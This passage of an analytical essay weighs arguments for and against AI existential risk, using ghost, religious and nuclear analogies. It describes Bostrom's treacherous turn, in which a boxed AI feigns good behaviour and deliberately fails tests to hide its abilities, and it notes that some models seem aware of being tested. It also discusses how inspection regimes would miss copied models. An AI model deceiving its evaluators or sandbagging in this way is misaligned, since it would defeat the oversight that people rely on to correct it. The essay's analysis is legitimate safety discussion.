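The second step has a more basic weakness, because an over-sensitive alarm can still carry information. Suppose a smoke alarm sounds at every fire and also on one ordinary morning in five, because of toast. Most of its alarms are false, but it is still five times as likely to sound when there is a fire as when there isn't. It would carry no information only if it sounded equally often in both cases. The fear of strangers does carry information, because by the psychologist's own account it rises with their power to do harm. The tracks of twenty people are scarier than the tracks of one, and a sophisticated weapon is scarier than a fishing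 pole.

### Pandas, dogs and paperclips

The rest of the Quillette essay is about AI itself and argues that intelligence need not bring aggression. Pandas, sloths and baleen whales are much cleverer than wasps and centipedes but much less dangerous. Evolution took thousands or millions of years to build aggression, and a machine would not acquire it by accident. People bred dogs to serve them and will design AI to do the same. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar point in a passage that introduces his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where he blames history's despots and serial killers on natural selection in one species of primate rather than on intelligence.

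Comparing fear of AI to belief in ghosts is a fair answer to anyone who imagines AI as a monster. Elon Musk encouraged that image in 2014 when he said that people developing AI were "summoning the demon". Demons are malicious by definition, so Musk assumed that AI would be hostile when he needed to argue for it.

The best-known argument for AI risk does not need a hostile motive. The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, reduces Nick Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence* (2014) to three premises:

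- The first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
- Almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal.
- Whatever its final goal, a superintelligence would probably want resources, including those that people depend on.

A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips might use up what people need to live without hating anyone. Bostrom's second premise is close to the psychologist's point about pandas, so they disagree about the third premise. Hunters who bore Steller's sea cow no ill will ate it to extinction within about thirty years of its discovery in 1741.

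LeCun rejects the third premise in a passage quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021). He says that evolution gave people their desire to control resources and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. In his view, a robot sent to fetch coffee would destroy everything in its path only if its makers were extremely talented and extremely careless. Yampolskiy replies that such drives can arise without anyone programming them, because they help with other goals. He also questions the comparison with dogs, because nobody can prove that a particular pit bull will be safe with everyone, and a more capable machine would be harder to vouch for.

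*Plenty of Room for AI-nxiety* (2018), a reply also published in Quillette, describes a danger that involves no hostility. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines a superintelligence with perfect morals. It discovers that living things almost always suffer more than they enjoy, that a survival instinct hides this from them, and that nobody can suffer from not existing. Out of kindness, it arranges for conscious life to end. The argument needs the premise that suffering outweighs happiness, which the reply acknowledges is hard to prove. But rejecting Metzinger's conclusion requires finding fault with a premise, and a theory about footprints doesn't do that.

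The psychologist's forecasts about AI were wrong. The essay describes one kind of AI that resembles parts of the nervous system but "can do almost nothing", and another that works very differently and can do amazing things such as win at chess. This was already out of date in 2017, because DeepMind's AlphaGo, which relied on neural networks, had beaten one of the world's best Go players the year before. Large neural networks now hold conversations, write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. The essay also called human-like AI unlikely for the next few decades, but machines matched people at much of their intellectual work in less than one decade.

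This progress also weakens the comparison with ghosts, which nobody can bring into a laboratory. Researchers can give an AI model a task, leave it an opportunity to cheat and record what it does, and the result doesn't depend on what first made them worry.

### Explaining away calm

Anyone can also make a debunking argument against people who are not worried. Yampolskiy mentions optimism bias, people's tendency to think misfortune is less likely to happen to them than to others. He adds that many AI researchers have careers, reputations and stock options that depend on unrestricted development, and recalls that tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. He also cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that people prefer not to believe in a superior machine because the prospect threatens their self-worth.

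Yampolskiy admits that he has an interest too, since safety researchers benefit when their field grows. He also declares a conflict of interest as a human who does not want to be exterminated. Both sides have possible motives for their views, so neither can win the argument by pointing to the other's motives. He is less fair when he likens sceptics to people who deny climate change. He concedes that the evidence of risk from superintelligence is weaker than the evidence about existing systems, because nobody can yet test a superintelligence.

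### Claims that nobody can disprove

Ghosts are also the standard example of a claim that no evidence could refute. If investigators spend a night in a haunted house and record nothing, a believer can say that the ghost avoids visitors. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, made a related complaint about AI risk in a 2016 talk. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) quotes him calling it "string theory for computer programmers", enjoyable to think about but out of reach of experiment.

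People who make this complaint often conflate two reasons for disbelief: that a claim was unlikely to begin with, and that evidence has counted against it. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance that a house is haunted. If a real ghost would show up on instruments nine times in ten, a night without a reading cuts the chance to about 0.1%. If a ghost would never show up on instruments, the chance stays at 1%. But the claim that a house has a ghost that never shows up on instruments is more specific than the claim that it has a ghost, so it should have started with a lower probability.

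A bad argument for a claim is not evidence against the claim. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance and then reads an unconvincing book about it can reasonably stay at 1%. They have evidence against the danger only if a prediction from a theory of it has failed. For example, if a theory implied that every chatbot above a certain size would openly threaten its users, millions of polite conversations would refute that theory.

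Ghosts start with a very low probability because a ghost would be a mind that goes on thinking after its brain has decayed, which conflicts with a great deal of biology. There is no comparable conflict with the idea of a machine smarter than a person, since brains are physical things that think and no known law makes the human brain the best possible one. A person may still doubt that such a machine would be dangerous, or that anyone will build it soon, but they need reasons other than the comparison with ghosts.

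### Who has to prove what

When neither side can prove its case, each tends to say the burden of proof lies with the other. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, writes that he will start worrying about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once someone convinces him that people are close to cloning dinosaurs. He also says that current coding models struggle to produce much beyond simple demonstrations, but models now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

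Bostrom's argument does not depend on when a breakthrough in artificial intelligence will come. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe, quotes his statement that his book does not assume one is near. Learning to control advanced AI might take decades, and if it does, waiting for proof that it was coming would leave too little time.

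In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander describes the opposite mistake of concluding that AI will be fine because nobody can predict anything about its future. He accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of reasoning this way. The Quillette psychologist comes close to it by saying that perhaps nobody is qualified to predict the future of AI and then recommending cautious optimism.

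Yampolskiy argues that AI developers, like other manufacturers, should have to show that their products are safe. This need not conflict with Newport's demand for evidence, because people can set one standard for believing a claim and another for permitting an action. Regulators don't assume that a new drug is poisonous, but they still require trials to show that it is reasonably safe before a company can sell it. Yampolskiy, however, wants developers to show that their AI will be safe whatever it learns and wherever people use it, while saying that the best anyone can hope for is some non-zero probability of safe behaviour. Such a standard amounts to a ban because nobody can meet it, and people who want a ban should argue for one openly.

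### Scientists at the séance

"Very smart people can also be very wrong," the Quillette psychologist writes of Musk and Stephen Hawking, and the history of belief in ghosts offers good examples. William Crookes, who discovered the element thallium, announced in the 1870s that he had walked arm in arm with a spirit called Katie King, who appeared at séances held by a young medium named Florence Cook. In 1880 a sceptical visitor to one of Cook's séances seized a supposed spirit and found it was Cook in her underclothes. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, defended mediums for decades. Oliver Lodge, a pioneer of radio, published a bestseller about messages he believed came from his dead son.

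They were mistaken partly because they lacked the relevant expertise. Crookes knew how to purify a metal, but a conjuror would have known more about what a medium could do in a dark room. In the 1880s S. J. Davey, a member of the Society for Psychical Research, learned conjuring, held fake séances at which writing appeared on slates, and asked his guests to write down what they had seen. Educated witnesses left out the moments when he switched the slates, and some were sure that the slates had never left their sight. After Davey's methods became public, Wallace suggested that Davey might really have been a medium.

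If intelligent people believe a claim, that is some reason to investigate it. The Victorian investigations were worth doing, since Davey's experiment taught psychologists a good deal about eyewitnesses. Such belief should count for more when the believers have the right skills and reached their views independently. Hinton and Bengio are better placed than Crookes was, since they helped to invent the methods behind current AI. But Yampolskiy argues that expertise in building AI is not expertise in its safety, just as an expert on cement may know little about where to put the emergency exits. He uses this argument against researchers who are sceptical of AI risk, but it applies equally to those who are alarmed by it.

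### Danaher and the sceptical theists

Wallace could always find a way to keep believing in mediums. In a 2015 paper, Danaher examines whether people who warn about AI have made their own belief just as hard to test. He writes as a sympathiser who wants to "debug" their argument, and he accepts most of what Bostrom says.

His comparison begins with the problem of evil. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. The philosopher William Rowe imagined a deer dying unseen in a forest fire. He argued that its pain seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none, and that this is evidence against such a God. Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems" to "probably". They say humans know little about what is good and how goods depend on one another, so God may have a reason for the deer's death that no human could grasp.

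People who doubt AI doom often propose that engineers keep a new AI in a sealed, simulated environment, or box, watch how it behaves in many situations, and release it only if it is consistently kind. Bostrom objects that an unfriendly AI might work out that it was in a box and behave well until nobody could stop it. He calls this the treacherous turn. The AI could also fail hard tests on purpose to hide its abilities, or even accept being shut down if it predicted that the programmers would then build a similar machine with the same goals.

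| | Sceptical theism | Treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| Superior mind | God | a superintelligence |
| What people observe | suffering that seems pointless | an AI that seems harmless |
| What critics infer | the suffering probably is pointless | the AI probably is harmless |
| Why believers reject this | God may have reasons beyond human understanding | the AI may have plans beyond human detection |

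Danaher notes three differences between theists' arguments about God and Bostrom's about superintelligence. God is as powerful as anything could be, while a superintelligence is only very powerful. God is supposed to have made the universe, but an AI did not. Theists explain away apparent evil, while Bostrom explains away apparent goodness.

Sceptical theism may have implications that its supporters would not accept. Suppose a believer walking in the woods finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. Anyone else would call an ambulance, but a person who thinks that terrible suffering may serve a hidden good cannot know whether a rescue would prevent that good. Critics of sceptical theism want believers to see where the principle leads and give it up, not to leave the child there.

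Danaher thinks the treacherous turn has a similar drawback, though it affects only beliefs about AI. If a machine could hide its intelligence completely, one might already be doing so. He suggests Google's self-driving car or Watson, the IBM system that won a television quiz, as candidates. He then develops two arguments with opposing conclusions.

One argument is that this result is absurd, so Bostrom should abandon or revise the idea. Engineers constantly infer from a system's past behaviour how it will behave next, and this has worked well. Danaher compares Bostrom with David Hume, who pointed out that no number of past sunrises proves that the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume's point is valid, but people sensibly ignore it in daily life. If the same is true of AI, careful testing is more useful than Bostrom allows, although AI may still be dangerous for other reasons.

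The other argument accepts the result and holds that people may find Bostrom's scenarios outlandish only because they cannot imagine what a much greater mind could do. If so, Bostrom is not worried enough, and researchers should stop all work on AI and hope that no existing system has already turned against humans. Danaher thinks one of his three differences helps this argument. The whole world is supposed to be God's work, so it offers some evidence of his intentions, but a few weeks of testing an AI in a box offer much less evidence about the AI. Danaher declines to choose between the two arguments and asks participants in the debate to decide how likely a scenario must be before it deserves attention.

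The comparison with Hume is the weakest part of the first argument, because a tested system, unlike the sun, may be able to detect that it is being observed. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had sold about eleven million diesel cars whose software could recognise an emissions test and run the engine more cleanly until the test was over. This did not require superintelligence. It gave regulators good reason to distrust laboratory results, but not every measurement of every car, since American researchers had exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

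The Volkswagen case suggests a position between Danaher's two extremes, because how much a passed test proves depends on how often a dangerous system would pass it. Suppose that 10% of new systems are dangerous and that safe ones always pass. The chance that a system which has passed is dangerous falls to about 0.6% if dangerous systems pass 5% of the time, but only to about 9% if they pass 90% of the time. Some current models show awareness that they are being tested, so developers cannot assume that the lower figure applies to them. Unlike theologians, however, developers can design tests that are harder to recognise or look for signs of deception inside the model.

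### Religion 2.0

Danaher distinguishes his argument from the common taunt that believers in superintelligence are waiting for "the Rapture of the nerds". The scholar of religion Robert Geraci made a serious version of that comparison in 2008. Ancient Jewish and Christian writers, living under hostile powers, expected God to end history, make a new world and give the faithful perfect bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in popular books by roboticists and futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to upload their minds into machines and live forever in virtual worlds. In their accounts, evolution rather than God guaranteed this future.

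Geraci wrote mainly about hopes, and his comparison fits Kurzweil much better than it fits an engineer who wants to know whether a model will obey an order to stop. A resemblance to scripture is also a poor guide to whether a claim is true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. Radio engineers detected radiation left over from the early universe in 1964, and nearly all astronomers now accept that the universe began in a hot, dense state.

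Cegłowski calls AI risk "Religion 2.0" and a "nerd Apocalypse", with immortality and a God that programmers build. His talk argues against it from the inside by disputing its premises. He denies that intelligence is a single quantity that someone can keep increasing, and remarks that Hawking, for all his brilliance, could not have talked a cat into a carrier. He also argues from the outside, setting the premises aside to look at what kind of people hold the belief, how they live and what it promises them.

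It is sometimes sensible to judge a belief from the outside, without working through the arguments for it. In 1997 thirty-nine members of the Heaven's Gate group killed themselves in California, believing that a spacecraft was following the comet Hale-Bopp and would collect their souls. A neighbour could know they were wrong without refuting their theology. Clever believers who have spent years on a subject can usually out-argue a newcomer, so a rule against following every argument to its end protects people from cults.

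Resemblance to a cult is a single piece of evidence. If believers in AI risk expect an apocalypse and some of them live together in shared houses, these are not two independent reasons to doubt them if both are part of that resemblance. The outside view also ignores the substance of the argument, which might be the only thing that distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of Cegłowski's talk, opens with an example. In 1945 physicists preparing to test the atomic bomb wondered whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. A few experts meeting in secret to discuss the end of the world would have looked ridiculous to an outsider, but Cegłowski calls their concern legitimate. They dealt with it by calculating how nitrogen would behave.

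The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, followed the same order in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), which deals with whether the core idea is right before turning to how people discuss it. That order makes sense for anyone with time to follow the argument. Most people don't have the time, and for them the outside view is a reasonable way to decide whether to read further, though a poor way to decide how dangerous AI is.

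### Pascal's wager

Cegłowski also objects that the belief distorts its holders' priorities. In a passage reproduced by Boing Boing (2016), he says that people who accept it must rank AI research above malaria, war and starving children, because the fate of "trillions and trillions of beings" depends on that research. He contrasts these priorities with the poverty he sees in California.

The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that believers gain infinite happiness if God exists. Any chance above zero, multiplied by infinity, is still infinite, so he concluded that it is rational to bet on God however unlikely God's existence is. The usual objection is that a different god might punish people for believing in the first one, and the wager gives no way to choose between them. A similar problem arises with AI, because there is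 some tiny chance that stopping it would deprive humanity of the one invention that could have saved it.

Whether the argument for concern about AI risk relies on Pascal's reasoning depends partly on the probability of catastrophe. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which would matter enormously even to someone who cared nothing for future generations. A one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight expected deaths, fewer than many ordinary hazards cause. To make such a small chance seem urgent, the arguer has to count future people. If 10,000 trillion people might otherwise live, the expected loss rises to ten million lives, nearly all of them those of people who may never exist.

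Yampolskiy uses Pascal's reasoning at one point, saying that even the tiniest probability of superintelligence, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, seems to count against scepticism. Danaher is more careful, saying in a footnote that nobody need take an infinitesimal risk seriously, but that a 5% or 10% chance may be enough given the stakes. People who put the risk that high can argue for taking it seriously without Pascal's wager, provided they have a good reason for their estimate.

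### Thiel's Antichrist

Religious comparisons usually come from people who think religion is false, but Peter Thiel, an investor and a Christian, drew one from his own faith in four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025. According to newspapers that obtained recordings, he suggested that the Antichrist, the deceiver whom some Christians expect before the end of the world, might come to power by talking constantly about catastrophe and offering safety from it. He said that in this century the Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and he gave Yudkowsky, whose institute he had once helped to fund, and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the type.

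The core of Thiel's worry is secular. He fears that frightened people may give a government powers they cannot take back. A treaty strong enough to stop anyone in the world from building a forbidden machine would require a lot of surveillance, and its supporters should explain to him who would control the inspectors. But he exaggerates what they want, since Yudkowsky proposes to stop one line of research, not all science.

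The theology makes honest discussion harder. If the deceiver comes offering safety, a sincere warning looks the same as a wicked one, and more persuasive warnings become more suspicious. A sceptical theist likewise treats the deer's death as something that can never count against belief in God. Thiel does take catastrophe seriously. He has said that people should fear Armageddon as well as the Antichrist, which leaves open how dangerous AI is.

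### Newport's fairy tale

In September 2026, several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building might kill billions of people within the next few years. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, replied that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence or whether one is possible. He says that larger language models will not be nearly enough and that many key innovations are still missing. He thinks the companies avoid this problem by claiming that their models will learn to build better models, an idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s.

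Newport still thinks the belief is dangerous, because people who expect to decide humanity's fate care less about the damage they do along the way. His example is a series of attacks that summer on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says OpenAI, eager to do well on a hacking test, removed restrictions from many AI agents and released them without adequate barriers. He compares this to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping one will finish the course without crashing. He wants governments to intervene against companies he says are trying to summon "a digital God".

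One reader commented on the essay that the best models had scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, in early 2026 and had solved it by September. Another replied that such tests measure contained knowledge rather than raw intelligence. That may be true of a particular test, but AI also already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Models have therefore begun helping to build better models, although nobody knows how far this will go. Newport could be right that important pieces are missing, but "we have no idea how to create such machines" is a much weaker claim than his heading, which says that the two leading companies cannot create them.

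Newport's account of motives is also hard to check. He says that OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public may have added to the pressure for a good result, but that conversations with people connected to the companies persuaded him that ideology matters more. A company with no interest in superintelligence might have taken the same risk to impress investors. The remedy would be much the same in either case, since a rule requiring secure barriers around hacking tests would apply to every company, whatever its beliefs about superintelligence. Many of the people whose fears Newport calls a fairy tale would support that rule.

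## Nuclear weapons as a precedent for artificial intelligence

People who want governments to restrain AI often compare it to nuclear weapons. In September 2026 a candidate to lead the United Nations called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Others use nuclear history to argue that experts are too quick to call a technology impossible. The two arguments need different evidence. The second usually begins with Ernest Rutherford's 1933 speech in Leicester, in which he dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms.

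### Moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, addressed the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The next day's *Times* reported his view that people who hoped to get power by transforming atoms were "talking moonshine". The physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces the passage.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin that spring after the Nazis took power, was in London when he read about the speech. As he waited to cross Southampton Row, he thought of a way to prove Rutherford wrong. A nucleus repels protons because both carry a positive charge, but it does not repel neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, one neutron would lead to two, then four, then eight. About eighty doublings would split every atom in a kilogram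 of uranium.

The American Nuclear Society's *80 years ago, Leo Szilard envisioned neutron chain reaction* dates the idea to 12 September, the day the report of Rutherford's verdict appeared. Many years later, Szilard could place it only between August and October. The popular claim that he overturned the verdict within 24 hours is therefore a reconstruction.

Rutherford was also less wrong than the story suggests. He was discussing experiments in which a new accelerator fired protons at atoms. A proton that hit a nucleus could release much more energy than it carried, but nearly all of them missed. *The Times* reported that he called this "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy", which is still true. Other reports attribute bolder claims to him. In a biography published in 1939, he says people are unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value,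 and that forecast failed. By 13 September, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) was reporting that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine, without identifying the experiments.

The historian John Jenkin, whom *Advent calendar #23* quotes, thinks Rutherford knew that neutrons might release the energy and deliberately played down the prospect to delay a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid that people would unlock the energy before they had learned to live in peace. A secret motive is hard to prove, but if Jenkin is right, the speech is a better example of an expert withholding some of what he thought than of an expert lacking imagination.

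Szilard also made many mistakes. He first chose beryllium as the element because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. In 1934 he applied for a patent, which he later assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The device it described relied partly on particles made of several neutrons stuck together and would not have worked. A physicist who read the patent then could reasonably have dismissed it.

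In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. Szilard saw at once that this might make a chain reaction possible, and asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to consult Enrico Fermi. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, retells the exchange. Fermi first answered "Nuts!", then explained that he meant a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. On 3 March 1939, Szilard and a colleague detected the extra neutrons in a laboratory in New York. *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (Wattenberg, 1993) describes how Fermi ran the first self-sustaining reaction under a grandstand in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

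### What Stuart Russell takes from it

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told this story in 2014, in a reply to Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the technologist Jaron Lanier. Lanier had compared the expected arrival of superintelligence with religious ideas about the end of days, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested that superintelligence was centuries away. Russell answered that a breakthrough may come within hours of an expert's denial. He used the example again in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Human Journey's *Human Compatible* quotes the moral he drew there: "Betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy, particularly when our future is at stake."

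One of Russell's targets was a 2016 report from a Stanford University project, which said that superhuman robots were not "on the horizon or probably even possible". In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he complains that the report gave no argument for this, and asks what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. That is a good question, but the Rutherford story adds little to it, because the report said "probably" and one expert's mistake can refute only a claim of certainty.

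The story does not provide a probability either. Scott Alexander came to think that it resembled the argument about coffee, and it shares that argument's weakness: anyone who looks for a mistaken expert will find one. People rarely retell cases in which the experts were right, such as physicists' rejection of perpetual motion. If no element had released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, Rutherford's boldest forecast would have stood, and few people would remember Szilard's walk.

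Russell claims no more than this. He wrote in 2014 that none of it proves AI will end the world, and that what matters is a convincing argument for a possibility that is more than infinitesimal. He has such an argument, and critics have to answer it whatever happened in 1933, because it does not depend on Rutherford. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he says that people cannot specify everything they care about, so a very capable machine that pursues a fixed objective may do great harm and resist correction.

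The same essay calls the breakthroughs that general-purpose AI would need "inherently unpredictable". It quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who said in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take between five and 500 years. This unpredictability makes it as risky to be confident that general-purpose AI will arrive soon as to be confident that it won't. Russell, for example, expected researchers to move away from heavy reliance on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, over the following decade, but so far such networks have produced most of the progress.

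In 1939, a measurement changed physicists' estimates of whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. They knew that it required each split nucleus to cause, on average, more than one further split. With an average of 0.9, a thousand splits lead to about 9,000 more and the reaction dies out. With an average of 1.1, the thousand become nearly 14 million after a hundred steps. By measuring this average, Fermi could move from thinking a chain reaction had a 10% chance of being possible to being nearly certain. Researchers have not agreed on any comparable number for AI.

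Russell draws a better comparison with nuclear power stations. He says that accusing him of being against AI is like accusing nuclear safety engineers of being against electricity. Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima deprived the world of much of the benefit of nuclear power, and between 1991 and 2010 the industry added capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. High construction costs also held the industry back, so the accidents explain only part of the slowdown. But the mechanism his argument relies on is plausible, since frightened voters could turn against AI in the same way.

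### Forty-three attempts to learn from nuclear history

Most researchers who compare AI with nuclear technology are looking for policy lessons. Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviewed 43 of their works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She searched academic databases and the web for articles, preprints and reports in English, then followed their references. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She excluded those that made no recommendations or did not engage properly with nuclear history or theory.

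These rules make sense for someone collecting lessons, but they tend to leave out critics who think there are none. The review is therefore a better guide to how people use the comparison than to how often it succeeds. Hatz sorted the works by the problem they address.

| Problem area | Nuclear material used | One lesson drawn for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a technology | Szilard, the Manhattan Project, the first plans for control | do not count on keeping a secret lead |
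| International security | deterrence, Cold War rivalry | closely matched rivals are especially dangerous |
| Institutions and treaties | inspections, arms control | chips are easier to check than software |
| Safety rules within a country | licensing and liability for power stations | developers should show that risks are below a set limit |

The philosopher Toby Ord draws a lesson about secrecy from the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies infiltrated despite its guards and fences. He argues that even with security that good, a leading AI company would have rivals close behind. That would leave it little time for safety research just before building its most powerful system, which is when some people hope it could do most of that work. The comparison is strong here because ideas leak regardless of what they are about.

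The review's central finding is that much of the comparison's value does not depend on close similarity between the two technologies. Hatz writes that nuclear history gives people concepts for thinking about strategy, shows them which approaches failed, and makes them willing to discuss a wider range of proposals. She contrasts these uses with copying a nuclear policy directly, which does require the technologies to be alike.

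### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control the world's uranium and every dangerous use of atomic energy. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto penalties for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it abstained when the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted in December. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949.

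The Baruch Plan is useful for widening debate because it shows that a government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history offered, on conditions, to give it up. Hatz cites researchers who have revived the idea of international control for AI, and the plan gives them an answer to the objection that serious politicians would never consider it. This argument requires only that the offer was real. It doesn't show that the proposal was wise, and the plan's failure is also part of the precedent.

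Using the Baruch Plan as a warning requires knowing why it failed. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviets rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will likewise reject any AI treaty that locks in one country's lead. They contrast it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the superpowers agreed to after each had become able to destroy the other. That may be right, but other historians' explanations include Soviet secrecy, quarrels over sovereignty and domestic politics. If Stalin was determined to have a bomb whatever the terms, fairer terms would not have helped, and the plan's failure does not show that rivals would reject an unequal AI treaty.

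Hatz's finding needs a qualification. Someone who says "this failed, so it will fail again" is assuming that the same mechanism applies in both cases, and has to show that the cause of the failure is present in the new one. This problem doesn't arise in her best examples of warnings, where a policy worked for nuclear technology but depended on something that AI lacks.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

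Under the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, each side keeps enough weapons to retaliate even after a surprise attack, so neither gains by attacking. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this idea to AI as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". They argued that if one state tried to dominate the others by building a superintelligence, its rivals could sabotage the project, for example by attacking its data centres, and that this threat would deter states from trying.

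Nuclear deterrence theory helps because it identifies the conditions that deterrence depends on, which can be checked one at a time. A nuclear attack is hard to miss and the victim can retaliate afterwards, whereas a bid for superintelligence may look like an ordinary commercial project, and rivals have to stop it before it succeeds. If rivals had a 60% chance of noticing in time and a 60% chance of crippling the project once they noticed, the builder would face a 36% chance of being stopped. A government that expected success to bring permanent supremacy might accept those odds.

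Rivals could also attack by mistake. Nuclear forces had false alarms too, but an officer who doubted a warning could wait, knowing his country could still retaliate. A government that waits too long to sabotage a superintelligence may not get another chance, so it would be more tempted to act on weak evidence.

Hendrycks and colleagues can use the concept of nuclear deterrence to ask who could stop whom, and critics can use it to find weak points in their argument, even if AI does not resemble a bomb. But the claim that deterrence kept the peace during the Cold War and will therefore keep the peace over AI depends on the same conditions holding in both cases, and at least two of them look doubtful.

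### An atomic agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Three leaders of OpenAI suggested in 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something similar. This proposal is among the most popular and most criticised in the works that Hatz reviewed.

Critics of the analogy list several differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Whether each difference matters depends on how the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material. A nuclear bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes a large, conspicuous plant. The agency's inspectors weigh the material, take samples and compare the results with the country's records. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so a discrepancy of that size is a reason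 for alarm.

| Difference | Effect on inspection |
|---|---|
| AI has uses throughout the economy | makes it harder, but the agency already inspects fuel that lights homes |
| private companies develop it | almost none |
| software is hard to detect and easy to copy | breaks the link for finished models |
| governments disagree about the danger | none on whether inspection would work, but it may stop them from agreeing to it |

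The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects privately owned reactors, in Japan for example. Governments sign the inspection agreements and require their companies to admit the inspectors. They could do the same for data centres, so private ownership is no barrier to inspecting them.

The main weakness of the analogy with nuclear weapons is that AI models can be copied. If a thief takes eight kilograms of plutonium, an inspector can notice that it is missing, but copying an AI model leaves the original in place. Inspectors could count the models in every registered data centre and find nothing missing. The copy might fit on a few disks and run in another country that evening.

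Counting chips is more promising, because training the most capable models takes a great many specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. Mauricio Baker argues that focusing inspections on this hardware might reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before. But chips, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation that could reveal a hidden store. Better methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability. If that number halved every year, a regulatory threshold of 10,000 chips would have to fall to about 300 after five years. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has fallen much more slowly.

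An agency of this kind could therefore monitor the training of new and very demanding systems, but it could not recall a system that had escaped. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), the Russian analyst Vadim Kozyulin calls an AI counterpart of the IAEA unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. His objection casts strong doubt on containing finished models, but less on inspecting large data centres.

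The atomic agency has a mixed record. Before 1991 Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency also took more than three years to set up, from President Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 to the start of its work in 1957. In November 2026 the UN secretary-general urged countries to establish safeguards for AI within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

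Several critics say that Hiroshima gave governments a shared understanding of the danger of nuclear weapons, and that governments have no such understanding of AI. They are right about AI, but they overstate how much that understanding helped after 1945. The great powers had seen what the bomb could do and still failed to agree on the Baruch Plan.

### Can talk of an arms race start one?

Politicians and journalists often describe the competition between the United States and China over AI as an arms race. The researchers covered in Hatz's review mostly reject that description for AI as a whole, because AI is not a weapon and most of its uses are civilian. They accept that a race in military AI is possible. Another concern is that calling the competition an arms race could turn it into one.

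Whether it could depends on what the rivals want. Suppose a government gives a score of 3 to the outcome in which both sides hold back, 2 to racing alone, 1 to both racing and 0 to holding back alone. If p is the probability that the rival is racing, the expected scores are:

hold back = 3(1 − p)

race = 2(1 − p) + p = 2 − p

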